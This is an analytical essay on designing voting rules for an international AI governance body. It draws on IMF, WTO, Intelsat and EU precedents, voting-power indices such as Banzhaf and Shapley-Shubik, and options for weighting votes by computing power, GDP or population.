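Any cap also needs the agreement of the state it would weaken. At the IMF, the United States could veto a cap, and a state negotiating over a new AI body could refuse to join. Brookings makes a milder proposal, that no member should have a formal veto but some important decisions should require a supermajority, even if this gives one or more large countries a veto in practice. For an AI body, that argument is convincing for treaty amendments but much less so for emergencies.

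### What happens when nobody can agree

A default rule determines what happens if a vote fails. In most organizations nothing changes, but founders can choose a different default, and that choice can matter more than the voting threshold.

Under the IMF's First Amendment, if a member disputes the Board's interpretation of the treaty, a committee whose members have one vote each can decide the question. Its decision stands unless the Assembly overturns it with 85 percent of the votes. The United States has enough votes to block that majority, so it can preserve a ruling it likes, but it needs many other members' votes to overturn one it dislikes.

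Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network, used a deadline to prevent deadlock over some decisions. The United States had more than half the votes, but on key questions it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent, which had to include some Europeans. Forethought reports that if members had not agreed after 60 days, the additional share needed for decisions on the budget, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 percent. The United States could get that much outside Europe, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it.

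The World Trade Organization (WTO) went furthest in limiting vetoes. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only by consensus, so the losing government could block it. Since the WTO began work in 1995, a ruling has taken effect unless every member agrees to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. Adoption is practically automatic because the winning government would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor.

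WTO members kept the ordinary consensus rule for appointing judges to the Appellate Body, so a single member could block an appointment. The body had seven judges with four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. The United States complained that the judges missed deadlines and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge, and from 2017 it blocked every appointment. When two terms ended on 10 December 2019, only one judge remained, too few to hear a new case. The last term expired on 30 November 2020, and the seats have been empty since. A proposal to start filling them had come up more than 80 times by early 2025, and the United States had turned it down each time.

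A government that loses a World Trade Organization case can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. The ruling cannot take effect until the appeal is over, so the losing government can once again block it. Reverse consensus, under which a ruling is adopted unless every member objects, was meant to remove that power. The EU, China and several other members set up a substitute appeals procedure in 2020, but it binds only members that join, and the United States has not joined.

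The automatic default probably contributed to the breakdown. Governments had no realistic way to reject a ruling they considered badly wrong, and blocking appointments was the strongest means of pressure left to them. Letting judges serve until their successors arrived, or letting a majority appoint them after a deadline, would have been the obvious repair, but it would not have solved this problem. An AI body that makes its findings hard to overturn should also have a way to correct bad ones.

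### Matching the rule to the decision

The five kinds of decision that an AI body would face call for different thresholds and defaults. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Decision | Possible threshold | If members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Adopting or updating a rule | Two-thirds of the Board | The old rule stays in force |
| Finding a breach | Two-thirds to reject the inspectors' finding | The finding stands |
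| Urgent measures | 60% to begin or renew | The measure lapses on a fixed date |
| Membership | Two-thirds to admit; 70% to suspend voting rights | The applicant waits; the member keeps its vote |
| Budget, head and amendments | Simple majority for budget and head; 80% for amendments | Last year's budget continues; a deputy serves as head; the treaty stays as it is |

The International Civil Aviation Organization offers a useful precedent for adopting rules. Its Council can adopt a safety standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard then takes effect unless a majority of member states register their disapproval. Governments that do not respond are treated as consenting, so they do not delay the standard. The weakness is that a state can depart from a standard by notifying the organization that its own practice differs. That may be tolerable for runway markings, but an AI body could hardly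 allow it for a limit on dangerous capabilities.

Full reverse consensus, under which a finding stands unless every member agrees to reject it, would be too strong for findings of breach. A rival government could keep a false finding in force by refusing to join the rejection. If two-thirds of the votes could overturn a finding, neither the accused state nor its accuser could decide the outcome alone.

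The IMF's rules on punishing members suit an AI body better than its rules on money do. The IMF can suspend a member's voting rights with 70 percent of the votes, while expulsion takes 85 percent. The United States, which holds more than 15 percent of the votes, could therefore block its own expulsion but not the suspension of its voting rights. An AI body has even more reason to make expulsion harder than suspension, because a state that loses only its vote still has to follow the rules.

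If the EU fails to adopt a budget on time, it can spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, which removes much of the advantage of delay. The same rule would keep an AI body's inspectors at work during a budget dispute, although it would not make a government pay its share.

### A pause that needs 85 percent

Voting thresholds for urgent measures are the hardest to set, because a high threshold can let a single state block action. Suppose a state with 17 percent of the votes hosts a leading developer, and inspectors conclude that the company is training a dangerous model. Every other member votes for a pause, but their 83 percent falls short of the 85 percent the treaty requires, so the training continues.

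Now suppose that a pause is already in force for all frontier developers, and that ending it also requires 85 percent. The danger has passed, but the same state wants more time for its company to catch up with foreign rivals. Every other member votes to lift the pause, but they again have only 83 percent, so it continues.

If starting a pause takes *s* percent of the votes and ending it takes *e* percent, nothing changes while support for the pause is above 100 − *e* percent and below *s* percent. With both thresholds at 85, this range runs from 15 to 85 percent. With both at 60, it runs only from 40 to 60 percent, and a state with 17 percent of the votes cannot block either decision alone. Simple majorities would nearly eliminate this range, but then a couple of small states could switch a pause on and off by changing sides.

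With an expiry date, the pause would end without a vote. Sixty percent of the votes could start a 30-day pause, which would lapse unless 60 percent renewed it. The state with 17 percent could neither prevent the pause nor prolong it on its own. Renewal must not require 85 percent, or the host state could end every pause after a month by voting no. To stop a majority from holding back a competitor indefinitely, each renewal could need slightly more support than the last, up to 75 or 80 percent. Voting may still be too slow if the training run has only days left, so the head of the Secretariat might need the power to order a stop of perhaps 72 hours while the Board meets.

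The host state would still have to carry out the pause order, and it might prefer to leave the body. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organizations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted votes than where they needed unanimity. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak states, which might otherwise fear joining. In an AI body, that right would matter most to the strongest states, because they have the developers that a pause would stop. An IMF member can leave on the day its written notice arrives, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. An AI treaty would need a notice period at least as long as the longest pause its Board could order.

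## Why a share of votes is not a share of power

Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg held one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, and that vote could never change a result. A proposal needed 12 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, so their yes votes always added up to an even number. Luxembourg could have changed the result only if they had added up to 11. Felsenthal and Machover (2003) use this case in *A Priori Voting Power* to show that a member can have votes but no power.

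Voting power here means how often a member's vote can change the result. The founders of an AI body could calculate it for any set of vote weights and any threshold before signing a treaty.

### Counting coalitions

The Banzhaf index takes its name from John Banzhaf, an American jurist who published it in 1965, although the British geneticist Lionel Penrose had worked out the main idea in 1946. To calculate it, list every possible coalition, meaning every set of members that might vote yes. With *n* members there are 2^*n* of them, including the coalition of everybody and the coalition of nobody. Pick out the ones with enough votes to win. In each of these, find the critical members, whose departure would turn the win into a loss. Then:

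Banzhaf index of a member = times that member is critical / times all members are critical, added together

Suppose members A, B, C and D hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes, and a proposal needs more than 50 to pass. Seven of the 16 possible coalitions have enough votes to pass it.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
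| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

A is critical five times, B and C three times each, and D once, for a total of 12. Their shares of power are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50% more votes than C but the same power, because C's 20 votes would be enough in every coalition that needs B's 30.

With a threshold of 85 votes, only two coalitions win: A, B and C together, and all four members. A, B and C are critical in both coalitions and D is critical in neither, so A, B and C each have a third of the power and D has none. A has the same power as C despite having twice as many votes.

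C is not better off, even though its share has risen from a quarter to a third. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the Banzhaf index compares members under one rule and cannot show whether a member gains when the rule changes. Measuring that gain requires an absolute measure, the probability that a member's vote decides the result if all the others vote by tossing a coin. The other three members can vote in eight ways, and C decides the result in three of them at the lower threshold but only two at the higher one.

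The body as a whole loses much more. Its capacity to act, which is the share of all coalitions that win, falls from 7/16 to 2/16. The American sociologist James Coleman proposed this measure in 1971, along with two others that separate a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate it. The first is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member left, and the second is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. When the threshold rises to 85, A's power to prevent action increases from 5/7 to 1, while its power to initiate action falls from 5/9 to 1/7.

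### The Shapley-Shubik index

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different index in 1954. In their model, members join a coalition one at a time, and the member whose votes bring the total to the threshold is pivotal. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal. The four members in the example can join in 24 orders, and this index gives them the same shares as Banzhaf's at both thresholds.

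The two indices give different results if the threshold is 70. A then has half of the power by the Banzhaf index and 7/12 by the Shapley-Shubik index. The other three members have only 60 votes in total, so A is pivotal in all six orders in which it comes last. The Shapley-Shubik index counts those orders separately, while the Banzhaf index counts them as a single coalition.

According to Felsenthal and Machover, the indices also measure different things. Shapley and Shubik's index, which comes from the theory of bargaining games, estimates how much of a fixed prize each member can expect when the winners divide it. Banzhaf's and Penrose's measures estimate each member's influence over whether a proposal passes. Coleman objected that most votes commit the whole group to an action and leave no prize to divide. Most decisions of an AI body would fit his description. For example, a pause on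 training would affect every state, however it voted. The Shapley-Shubik index would suit a vote on how to divide a stock of computing power.

The choice of index can make a large difference in a big organization. In an example from Petróczy, one member has 20 percent of the votes and 200 small members share the rest equally. Under a simple majority rule, the large member has 98 percent of the power by the Banzhaf index and 25 percent by the Shapley-Shubik index. The Banzhaf index treats each vote as a coin toss, and if 200 small states toss coins, their yes votes nearly always come to about 40 percent of the total, which leaves the large member to decide. Petróczy uses the Banzhaf index because earlier research found that the Shapley-Shubik index understates the influence of the largest members in bodies of this kind. That may be right, but 98 percent is also hard to believe, because small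 states talk to each other before they vote, and a few dozen of them acting together would end the large member's dominance.

### The IMF's voting power at different thresholds

The 191 members of the IMF's Board of Governors, in which every member state votes, could form about 3 × 10^57 coalitions, far too many for any computer to list. *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (Kurz, 2016) calculates exact values for both indices without listing them all. Because many coalitions have the same number of votes, a program can add the members one by one and keep count of how many coalitions reach each total.

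In *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (2002) calculated the Banzhaf index from the 1999 votes. The table shows some of these results beside Petróczy's for the current votes.

| | Share of votes | Share of power, simple majority | Share of power, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1999 (Leech) | 17.55% | 25.40% | 3.57% |
| United States, current (Petróczy) | 16.49% | 23.26% | 2.90% |
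| China, current (Petróczy) | 6.08% | 5.49% | 2.90% |
| Ethiopia, current (Petróczy) | 0.09% | 0.08% | 0.15% |

For ordinary decisions in the IMF, the United States has about two-fifths more power than its share of the votes, and the other members have slightly less than theirs. *A New Analysis of A Priori Voting Power in the IMF* (Leech and Leech, 2013) found the same pattern after later changes to quotas. When a decision requires 85 percent of the votes, the advantage disappears. The United States can block a proposal alone, but it needs so many other members to pass one that its share of power is the same as China's.

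Leech concluded that the American veto works against American interests. He calculated that the United States' power to initiate action falls from 76 percent at a simple majority to 28 percent at a 60 percent threshold and about 0.001 percent at an 85 percent threshold. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations that created the IMF, made a similar point in 1943. He told the House of Lords that the American plan, which required a four-fifths majority for major decisions, might involve a "somewhat greater surrender of national sovereignty than do our own." For example, a few gold-producing countries could have stopped the United States from changing the dollar's value in gold.

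This argument is persuasive for a government that wants the organization to act. It would be less persuasive to a state that hosts frontier developers and joins an AI body mainly to protect them from restrictions. A strong power to block action could serve such a state very well, even if it had almost no power to initiate action.

Petróczy looked for the threshold at which shares of power come closest to shares of votes. She calculated the Banzhaf index for all members at thresholds from 50 to 87 percent and measured the gap in several ways, including the sum of the differences and the largest ratio between any member's power and its votes. The best fit was at 58 or 59 percent, depending on the measure. Below that, the United States has a larger share of power than of votes, and well above it, power is spread more equally than votes.

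The next table shows this using the sum of the squared shares, a standard measure of concentration that is higher when a few members hold most of the total. The sum is 0.0476 for the vote shares.

| Threshold | Concentration of power, from Petróczy | Coalitions that win, from Leech |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0712 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.0599 | 36% |
| 60% | 0.0438 | 22% |
| 65% | 0.0345 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.0291 | 3% |

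Raising the IMF's voting threshold from 50 to 58 percent brings members' shares of power closer to their shares of votes, but it cuts the IMF's capacity to act by almost half. At 85 percent, Leech found that only about one in 80,000 possible coalitions has enough votes to win. Members have still passed several quota increases at that threshold because they negotiated before voting.

Leech proposed adjusting the votes instead. He started with the power each member should have, guessed a set of vote weights, calculated the power they produced, and adjusted the weights until it matched the target. To have 17.55 percent of the power at a simple majority, the United States would need only 14.06 percent of the votes. At a threshold of 85 percent, it would need 69.78 percent of the votes for the same power. This method would suit an AI body better than a compromise threshold, because the founders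 could choose a threshold based on how quickly the body must act and then fit the weights to it. But they would need a separate set of weights for each threshold, and finance or technology ministers would have to explain at home why, for example, 14.06 percent of the votes gives a country 17.55 percent of the power.

A change in a country's share of votes can move its power in the opposite direction. Petróczy cites a 1980 study by Dreyer and Schotter of the IMF's Second Amendment, which raised the remaining 80 percent thresholds to 85 percent. The study found that 38 countries would lose voting share under the proposed changes but gain power, as measured by the Banzhaf index. A government that bargains only over its share of votes could therefore push for a change that reduces its power.

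### Representing populations of unequal size

An AI body might want to give every person in the world equal influence. Penrose argued that a state's power should then grow with the square root of its population, because votes in proportion to population would give citizens of large countries too much influence.

The argument assumes that every citizen votes yes or no independently, with equal probability, and that the government then casts the country's vote as the majority wishes. In a country with *n* voters, the yes share will average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. Results therefore cluster more tightly around an even split as the country grows. The chance that one citizen's vote decides the national result is about

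√(2/π) × 1/√*n*, or roughly 0.8/√*n*

A citizen's chance of casting the decisive vote at home is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and about 1 in 12,500 in one with 100 million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but each has a tenth of the influence at home. A citizen's influence on the international body is this chance multiplied by the chance that the country's vote is decisive there. Citizens of the two countries therefore have equal influence on the body if the larger country has ten times the power of the smaller one. By this rule Ethiopia should have more than 100 times as much power as Tuvalu, but at the IMF it has three times as many votes.

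But people watch the same news and live through the same recessions, and their votes tend to move together, unlike coin tosses. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss assumption on real elections. If it held, the winner's margin, as a proportion of the vote, would shrink in proportion to *n*^−0.5, where *n* is the size of the electorate. In state results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was *n*^−0.16. Elections to Congress and state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, showed a similarly weak effect of size.

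They also ran a simulation that shows why the rule fails. They removed the national swing from each presidential election, shuffled the congressional districts at random and combined them into imaginary states. These states followed the square-root pattern almost perfectly, with an exponent of −0.494 compared with the predicted −0.5. Real states depart from the pattern because their voters' choices are correlated.

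Across all these elections, Gelman and colleagues estimated that a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^0.9. A country with 100 times the population should then have about 63 times the power, much closer to simple proportion than the ten times given by the square-root rule. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that square-root weights are fair if all citizens' preferences are independent, but proportional weights quickly become fairer once opinion divides along constituency borders.

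Opinion on AI could easily divide that way. If one country's pensions depend on a company that another country wants to restrict, their citizens will not vote independently of one another. This makes the square root a weak basis for an AI body's voting weights, at least in democratic principle. It may still be a useful compromise between one vote per state and one vote per person, and its defenders would do better to present it that way. No formula of this kind helps citizens whose government does not consult them.

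### Blocs and unknown alliances

The Banzhaf index of voting power counts every coalition of states equally, so a coalition of the United States, Iran and Cuba counts as much as one of the United States, Canada and Britain. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) objected in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that power indices either ignore what governments want or account for it in ways that give unstable results. They added that no index captures the power to set the agenda, which in the EU lies largely with the Commission, which drafts the laws. In an AI body, the Secretariat might have similar power if the Board could vote only on measures proposed by the Secretariat's inspectors.

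A fixed bloc can greatly change the result. If B and C always vote together in the four-member example, where winning takes more than 50 votes, they act as one member with 50 votes. Three coalitions then win: the bloc with A, the bloc with D, and all the members together.

| | A (40 votes) | B and C (50 votes) | D (10 votes) | Coalitions that win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50, no bloc | 5/12 | 6/12 | 1/12 | 7 of 16 |
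| More than 50, B and C in a bloc | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/5 | 3 of 8 |
| At least 85, no bloc | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 of 16 |
| At least 85, B and C in a bloc | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 of 8 |

A's share of power falls from 42 to 20 percent, although it has lost no votes. It is now no stronger than D, which has a quarter as many votes, because the bloc can win with either of them. At the higher threshold, A gains from the same alliance because it has to reach agreement with one partner instead of two. The body's capacity to act doubles there for the same reason.

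Blocs of this kind are plausible in an AI body. The 27 EU states together have more votes at the IMF than the United States, and Petróczy cites work by Strand and Rapkin in which a united European bloc could match or exceed American power. The United States remained dominant in nearly all the other groupings they tried. Researchers have also built alliances into the indices. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) treats the groups of countries that share a seat on the IMF's Board as fixed blocs, although a small member may have little influence inside its group. In another index that Petróczy describes, countries are more likely to side with neighbors and economic partners. At an 85 percent threshold, this index gives the group that includes the Netherlands more power than the United States.

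Felsenthal and Machover reply that critics mistake the purpose of an ordinary index, which is to measure the power that the rules themselves give a member. They argue that people who write a constitution should judge its rules as if they knew nothing about future alliances. Similarly, it is worth checking that the law treats two people equally, even though equal treatment does not make them equally successful. Alliances also change, while voting rules can last for decades.

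Garrett and Tsebelis replied in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999) that not knowing the future is different from treating every future as equally likely. This is a strong objection to using the index to forecast who will win. It is a weaker objection to using the index to find members like Luxembourg whose votes can never affect the result, because that defect doesn't depend on how likely any coalition is.

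A laboratory experiment described in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* gives the indices some support. Subjects in supervised online chat rooms bargained with blocks of votes, mainly by trading support. Two standard indices reflected the subjects' power, while simple vote shares did not. But the experiment was designed to remove friendships, ideology and other outside pressures, which critics say the indices leave out.

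The founders of an AI body would know more than people behind a veil of ignorance. They would know which states host the frontier developers now and which of those states are rivals, but not which states would host them ten years later. They should calculate each member's power under each proposed rule, first with every state independent and then with each of the alliances that seem most likely, such as a US-led group, a united EU or a common front of states without developers. If a member has no power in any of these cases, or if a single bloc can decide everything in a likely case, the founders can still change the weights or the threshold before anyone has a vested interest in the result.

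## What AI votes could be weighted by, and how weights are revised

The founders of an AI body have to agree on what vote weights should measure before they can set them. The IMF's formula measures economies. Commodity organizations, as Forethought notes, have used imports and exports, which suited them because their work was narrow and trade was easy to count. For AI, there are several possible measures, and they produce very different results. The Next Web (2026), summarizing Stanford's AI Index, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. American companies released 50 notable models that year and Chinese companies released 30, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. In measured performance, American models led by less than three percentage points.

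### Seven possible measures

| Measure | Whom it favors | Can outsiders check it? | How a state could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power on its territory | Hosts of data centers | Partly, from chip sales, customs records and inspections | Attract foreign data centers; count planned ones |
| Computing power its firms own | Home states of cloud companies | Partly, from company accounts and chip orders | Persuade companies to move their headquarters |
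| Frontier models developed there | Home states of leading developers | Releases are public, but "frontier" is a judgment | Split one release into several; add a local partner |
| Funding paid in | Rich states | Easily | Pay more |
| GDP | Large economies | Fairly well | Overstate output |
| Population | Populous states | Fairly well | Overcount in the census |
| Equal votes | Small states | There is nothing to measure | Win over small states with aid |

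Computing power, the capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI models, is the measure most closely related to an AI body's work. Inspectors could count much of it because its supply is concentrated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Inspectors could start at the factory and follow the chips through customs. The chip database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses roughly this method, combining customs and production data to estimate where the chips are.

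Estimates of computing power still differ. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the United States at 75 percent of frontier computing power, China at 15, the EU at less than 5 and everyone else at 5. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, which covers 482 clusters with a confirmed location and known performance, puts the United States at 77.6 percent and China at 10.8. The gap of about four points in China's share is acceptable for research, but governments would dispute it if votes depended on these estimates.

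Announced projects could distort the count much more. A ranking by Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, puts the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million "H100 equivalents" (a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips) from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to do the work of more than 120 H100s. The total also exceeds the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the entire world, so it presumably includes unbuilt data centers.

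Counting chips by owner instead of location would make little difference to the United States today. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the two measures could soon diverge, as Gulf states offer energy and capital to attract developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi would count for the Emirates by location and for the United States by ownership. Location makes more sense for an AI body, because the Emirati government is the one that could send in inspectors or cut the power.

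Neither measure shows how the chips are used. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI. A country could therefore gain votes by hosting thousands of chips used to answer customer-service questions.

Counting frontier models would avoid that problem, but the count is more erratic. Fudan University gives earlier totals of 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. The American share of the two countries' combined total fell from 80 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2025, when the totals were 50 and 30. Much depends on a few companies' release schedules. According to Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, OpenAI alone released 19 models in 2025, and a company can easily turn one release into three by naming each size separately. Governments could also exploit international projects. Poleg,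 who charts the computing power behind frontier models, splits a model equally among its developers' countries. That is reasonable for a chart, but under a voting rule a government could claim half a model by attaching one small local laboratory to a foreign project.

Funding is the easiest measure to verify, but also the easiest to buy. ITER, the international fusion project, allots votes by contribution, which gives Europe 45.6 percent and each of the six other members 9.1 percent, according to Forethought. That suits a project that mainly needs money to build a reactor. An AI body would be much cheaper. With a hypothetical budget of $1 billion a year, 1 percent of the votes would cost $10 million. By comparison, Carnegie expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. The price would still be high for poor countries. *The Global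 Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) finds that voting power at the IMF costs low-income countries 26 times as much relative to GDP.

GDP and population are poor measures of a state's part in AI, but statistical offices already produce both for other purposes. A government that exaggerated its GDP to gain votes might also raise its dues in several organizations. Population can also be justified as a rough measure of how many of a state's people would suffer if a dangerous system escaped control. Equal votes rest on the idea that states are equal in law, and they require no verification.

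### Votes for building more data centers

Weighting votes by computing power would reward the build-up that an AI body may need to restrain. Suppose computing power determines a quarter of all votes, and China doubles its capacity while no one else adds any. China's share of computing power rises from 15 to 26 percent, and its share of the votes rises by 2.8 points, while the United States loses about 2.4 points. If the body had ordered a halt to new construction, China would have gained votes by breaking the rule, including votes on how to respond to the breach.

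The founders could count only chips that inspectors had verified, and exclude any that a state installed in breach of the rules. Hidden clusters would then earn no votes, and governments would have a reason to declare their chips. States would still gain votes by building lawfully, so they would have a reason to oppose limits on construction. Fixing each state's share as of a date before the treaty was signed would remove that incentive, but the weights would soon be out of date.

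Computing power would work better as a basis for inspections and dues than for votes. A state with more chips would receive more inspectors and pay higher dues, neither of which would give it a reason to build more computing capacity. But the United States might not join a body that ignored computing power, its largest advantage, when allotting votes.

### An illustrative formula

A formula with four of the measures shows how much the choice matters:

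Vote share = *c* × computing power + *g* × GDP + *p* × population + *e* × equal share

Each measure is a percentage of the world total, and the four coefficients add up to 1. The computing figures come from MUFG's breakdown, using its upper limit of 5 percent for the EU. That breakdown does not list India or Africa separately, so the figures below of 1 percent for India and 0.5 percent for Africa are assumptions. The GDP and population figures are rounded recent values, with GDP at market exchange rates. The equal shares assume 193 member states.

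| Share of world total | Computing power | GDP | Population | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 26% | 4% | 0.5% |
| China | 15% | 18% | 17% | 0.5% |
| EU (27 states) | 5% | 18% | 5.5% | 14% |
| India | 1% | 3.5% | 18% | 0.5% |
| Africa (54 states) | 0.5% | 2.5% | 19% | 28% |

The coefficients in the next table are also only illustrative. The first four rows raise the weight of computing power in steps and keep the other three measures in the same proportion to each other. The last row gives more weight to population and equal votes.

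| Computing / GDP / population / equal | United States | China | EU | India | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 50 / 25 / 25 | 14.1% | 13.4% | 13.9% | 6.4% | 13.0% |
| 20 / 40 / 20 / 20 | 26.3% | 13.7% | 12.1% | 5.3% | 10.5% |
| 40 / 30 / 15 / 15 | 38.5% | 14.0% | 10.3% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| 60 / 20 / 10 / 10 | 50.7% | 14.4% | 8.6% | 3.2% | 5.5% |
| 0 / 20 / 50 / 30 | 7.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 9.9% | 18.4% |

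The American share changes most. For every ten percentage points the founders add to the coefficient for computing power, keeping the other three in proportion, the United States gains about six percentage points of the vote. It could veto decisions that need 85 percent of the vote if the coefficient were about 1.5 percent, and decisions that need 70 percent if it were about 26 percent. At about 59 percent, the United States would hold an outright majority.

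China's share barely changes, because it has between 15 and 18 percent of the world total on every measure except equal votes. When bargaining over the coefficients, its government would have little reason to care about its own percentage but plenty of reason to care about the gap with the United States, which ranges from almost nothing to 36 points. India and Africa have roughly three times as many votes in the last row as in the row above it.

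The result also depends on whose data the body uses. With the computing shares from Visuals for Humans, China's share in the fourth row would fall from 14.4 to 11.8 percent. If India had 3 percent of the world's computing power instead of 1, its share in that row would rise from 3.2 to 4.4 percent. A smaller coefficient for computing power would reduce both changes.

### Four reviews at the IMF

The IMF's treaty requires a review of quotas at least every five years, but members have to propose a change only if they consider it appropriate. The last four reviews show that requiring a review can achieve little.

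In December 2010, at the end of the 14th review, the Assembly approved a plan to double quotas and move about six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing economies. Members hoped to put it into effect by October 2012. The package included a treaty amendment that needed 85 percent of the votes, and the US government could not accept it without approval from Congress, which came only in December 2015. The reform took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the Assembly's vote. In November 2025, when the Board gave members more time to consent to a later quota increase, it also extended the period for the 2010 increases, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025).

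The IMF's 15th quota review ended in February 2020 without changing quotas. The United States had opposed an increase, and members instead expanded an arrangement under which some of them lend the IMF extra money. This addressed the shortage of resources without changing the distribution of votes.

The 16th review ended in December 2023 with an agreement to raise every member's quota by 50 percent. Context.ph reported that many members would also have supported a change in quota shares, but the agreed proposal left them unchanged. The increase needs the consent of members holding 85 percent of all quotas, so it cannot take effect without the United States, which holds 17.4 percent. According to Bretton Woods Project (2026), the United States had not ratified the increase by April 2026. The Board had already moved the deadline to 15 May 2026, and in May it approved another extension. In October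 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the IMF had sufficient resources (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026), so the Treasury may not see the increase as urgent.

The 17th review should end in 2028. The Assembly had asked the Board to develop possible approaches to changing shares, including a new formula, by June 2025. In April 2026 the members had a short list of principles and had agreed to keep working on a formula. The IMF (2026) says the principle against excessive change in a single review covers both increases and decreases.

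That principle could keep the present shares in place for a long time. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques calculate in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula* that strictly applying the existing formula to all quotas would raise China's share of the votes from 6.08 to 13.84 percent. If the members allowed a rise of one percentage point per review, China would need eight reviews, or about forty years, to reach that share.

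### Why the losers can stop a revision

Increasing China's share reduces the shares of others. Under the strict calculation, the US share would fall to 13.99 percent, too low for a veto, so the United States would have to vote to give up its own veto.

Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques design their quota formula within this limit. They treat a reform as politically feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep their power to block decisions and China does not gain it. Their formula gives 85 percent of the weight to a blend of GDP measures and 15 percent to variability, and applies an exponent of 0.903 that shifts more share to small economies. Emerging and developing countries other than China would see their quota share rise from 32.04 to 36.2 percent. The proposal is sensible for the IMF as it stands, but it also shows how much an early veto can constrain later reformers, who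 have to start from the veto and fit their idea of fairness around it.

Nearly every option gives some members a reason to prefer the present arrangement. Rich countries, many of the poorest members, and the emerging and developing regions outside Asia would all object to a strict calculation because they would lose share. Increasing basic votes would help small members, and basic votes could rise from 5.5 to 14.3 percent of the total before the United States lost its veto. But China's share would then shrink unless it received a separate increase.

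Countries with too few votes also have little leverage. In Stanford News' *Stanford scholar examines how international institutions evolve when confronted with rising countries*, the political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues that building a successful competitor to the IMF is very hard, so dissatisfied members have few alternatives and a weaker bargaining position.

The World Bank reviews its shareholding every five years, with similar results. Its 2010 review moved a modest share of votes to a group labeled developing and transition countries, but this included several high-income economies, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank Shareholding Review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025). The same article expressed hope that the 2025 review would split votes more evenly between shares and membership. That had not happened by April 2026, when basic votes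 were still a small fraction of the total at the bank's main lending arm.

### Intelsat, where votes followed use

Intelsat, the satellite organization, revised its weights much more successfully, and one published design for an AI body uses it as a model. Intelsat's first agreement, from 1964, was explicitly temporary. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the original shares, which set both contributions and votes. The United States had 61 percent, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each.

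The rules protected American control but left some room for others. New members could take no more than 17 percent in total, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion, so the US share could not fall below about 50.6 percent. An ordinary decision needed a majority of the votes cast, which the United States had by itself. Fourteen kinds of decision required the extra 12.5 points of support. For some of them, the requirement fell to 8.5 points to end a deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan, the only other founders outside Europe, had exactly 8.5 points between them.

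The agreement set a target of 1 January 1970 for a permanent replacement, but it had no expiry date and stayed in force until the replacement was ready. Negotiations overran, and the permanent agreement took effect three years late, on 12 February 1973. It required approval from members with at least two-thirds of the shares, so the United States could have kept the temporary rules in place indefinitely by withholding its approval.

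| | US share | Rule for important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61% | The US share plus 12.5 points, or plus 8.5 on some matters after 60 days |
| Until early 1973 | At least 50.6% | The same |
| From February 1973 | Based on use, with votes capped at 40% | Four Board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all Board members but three |
| 1996 | 19% | The same |

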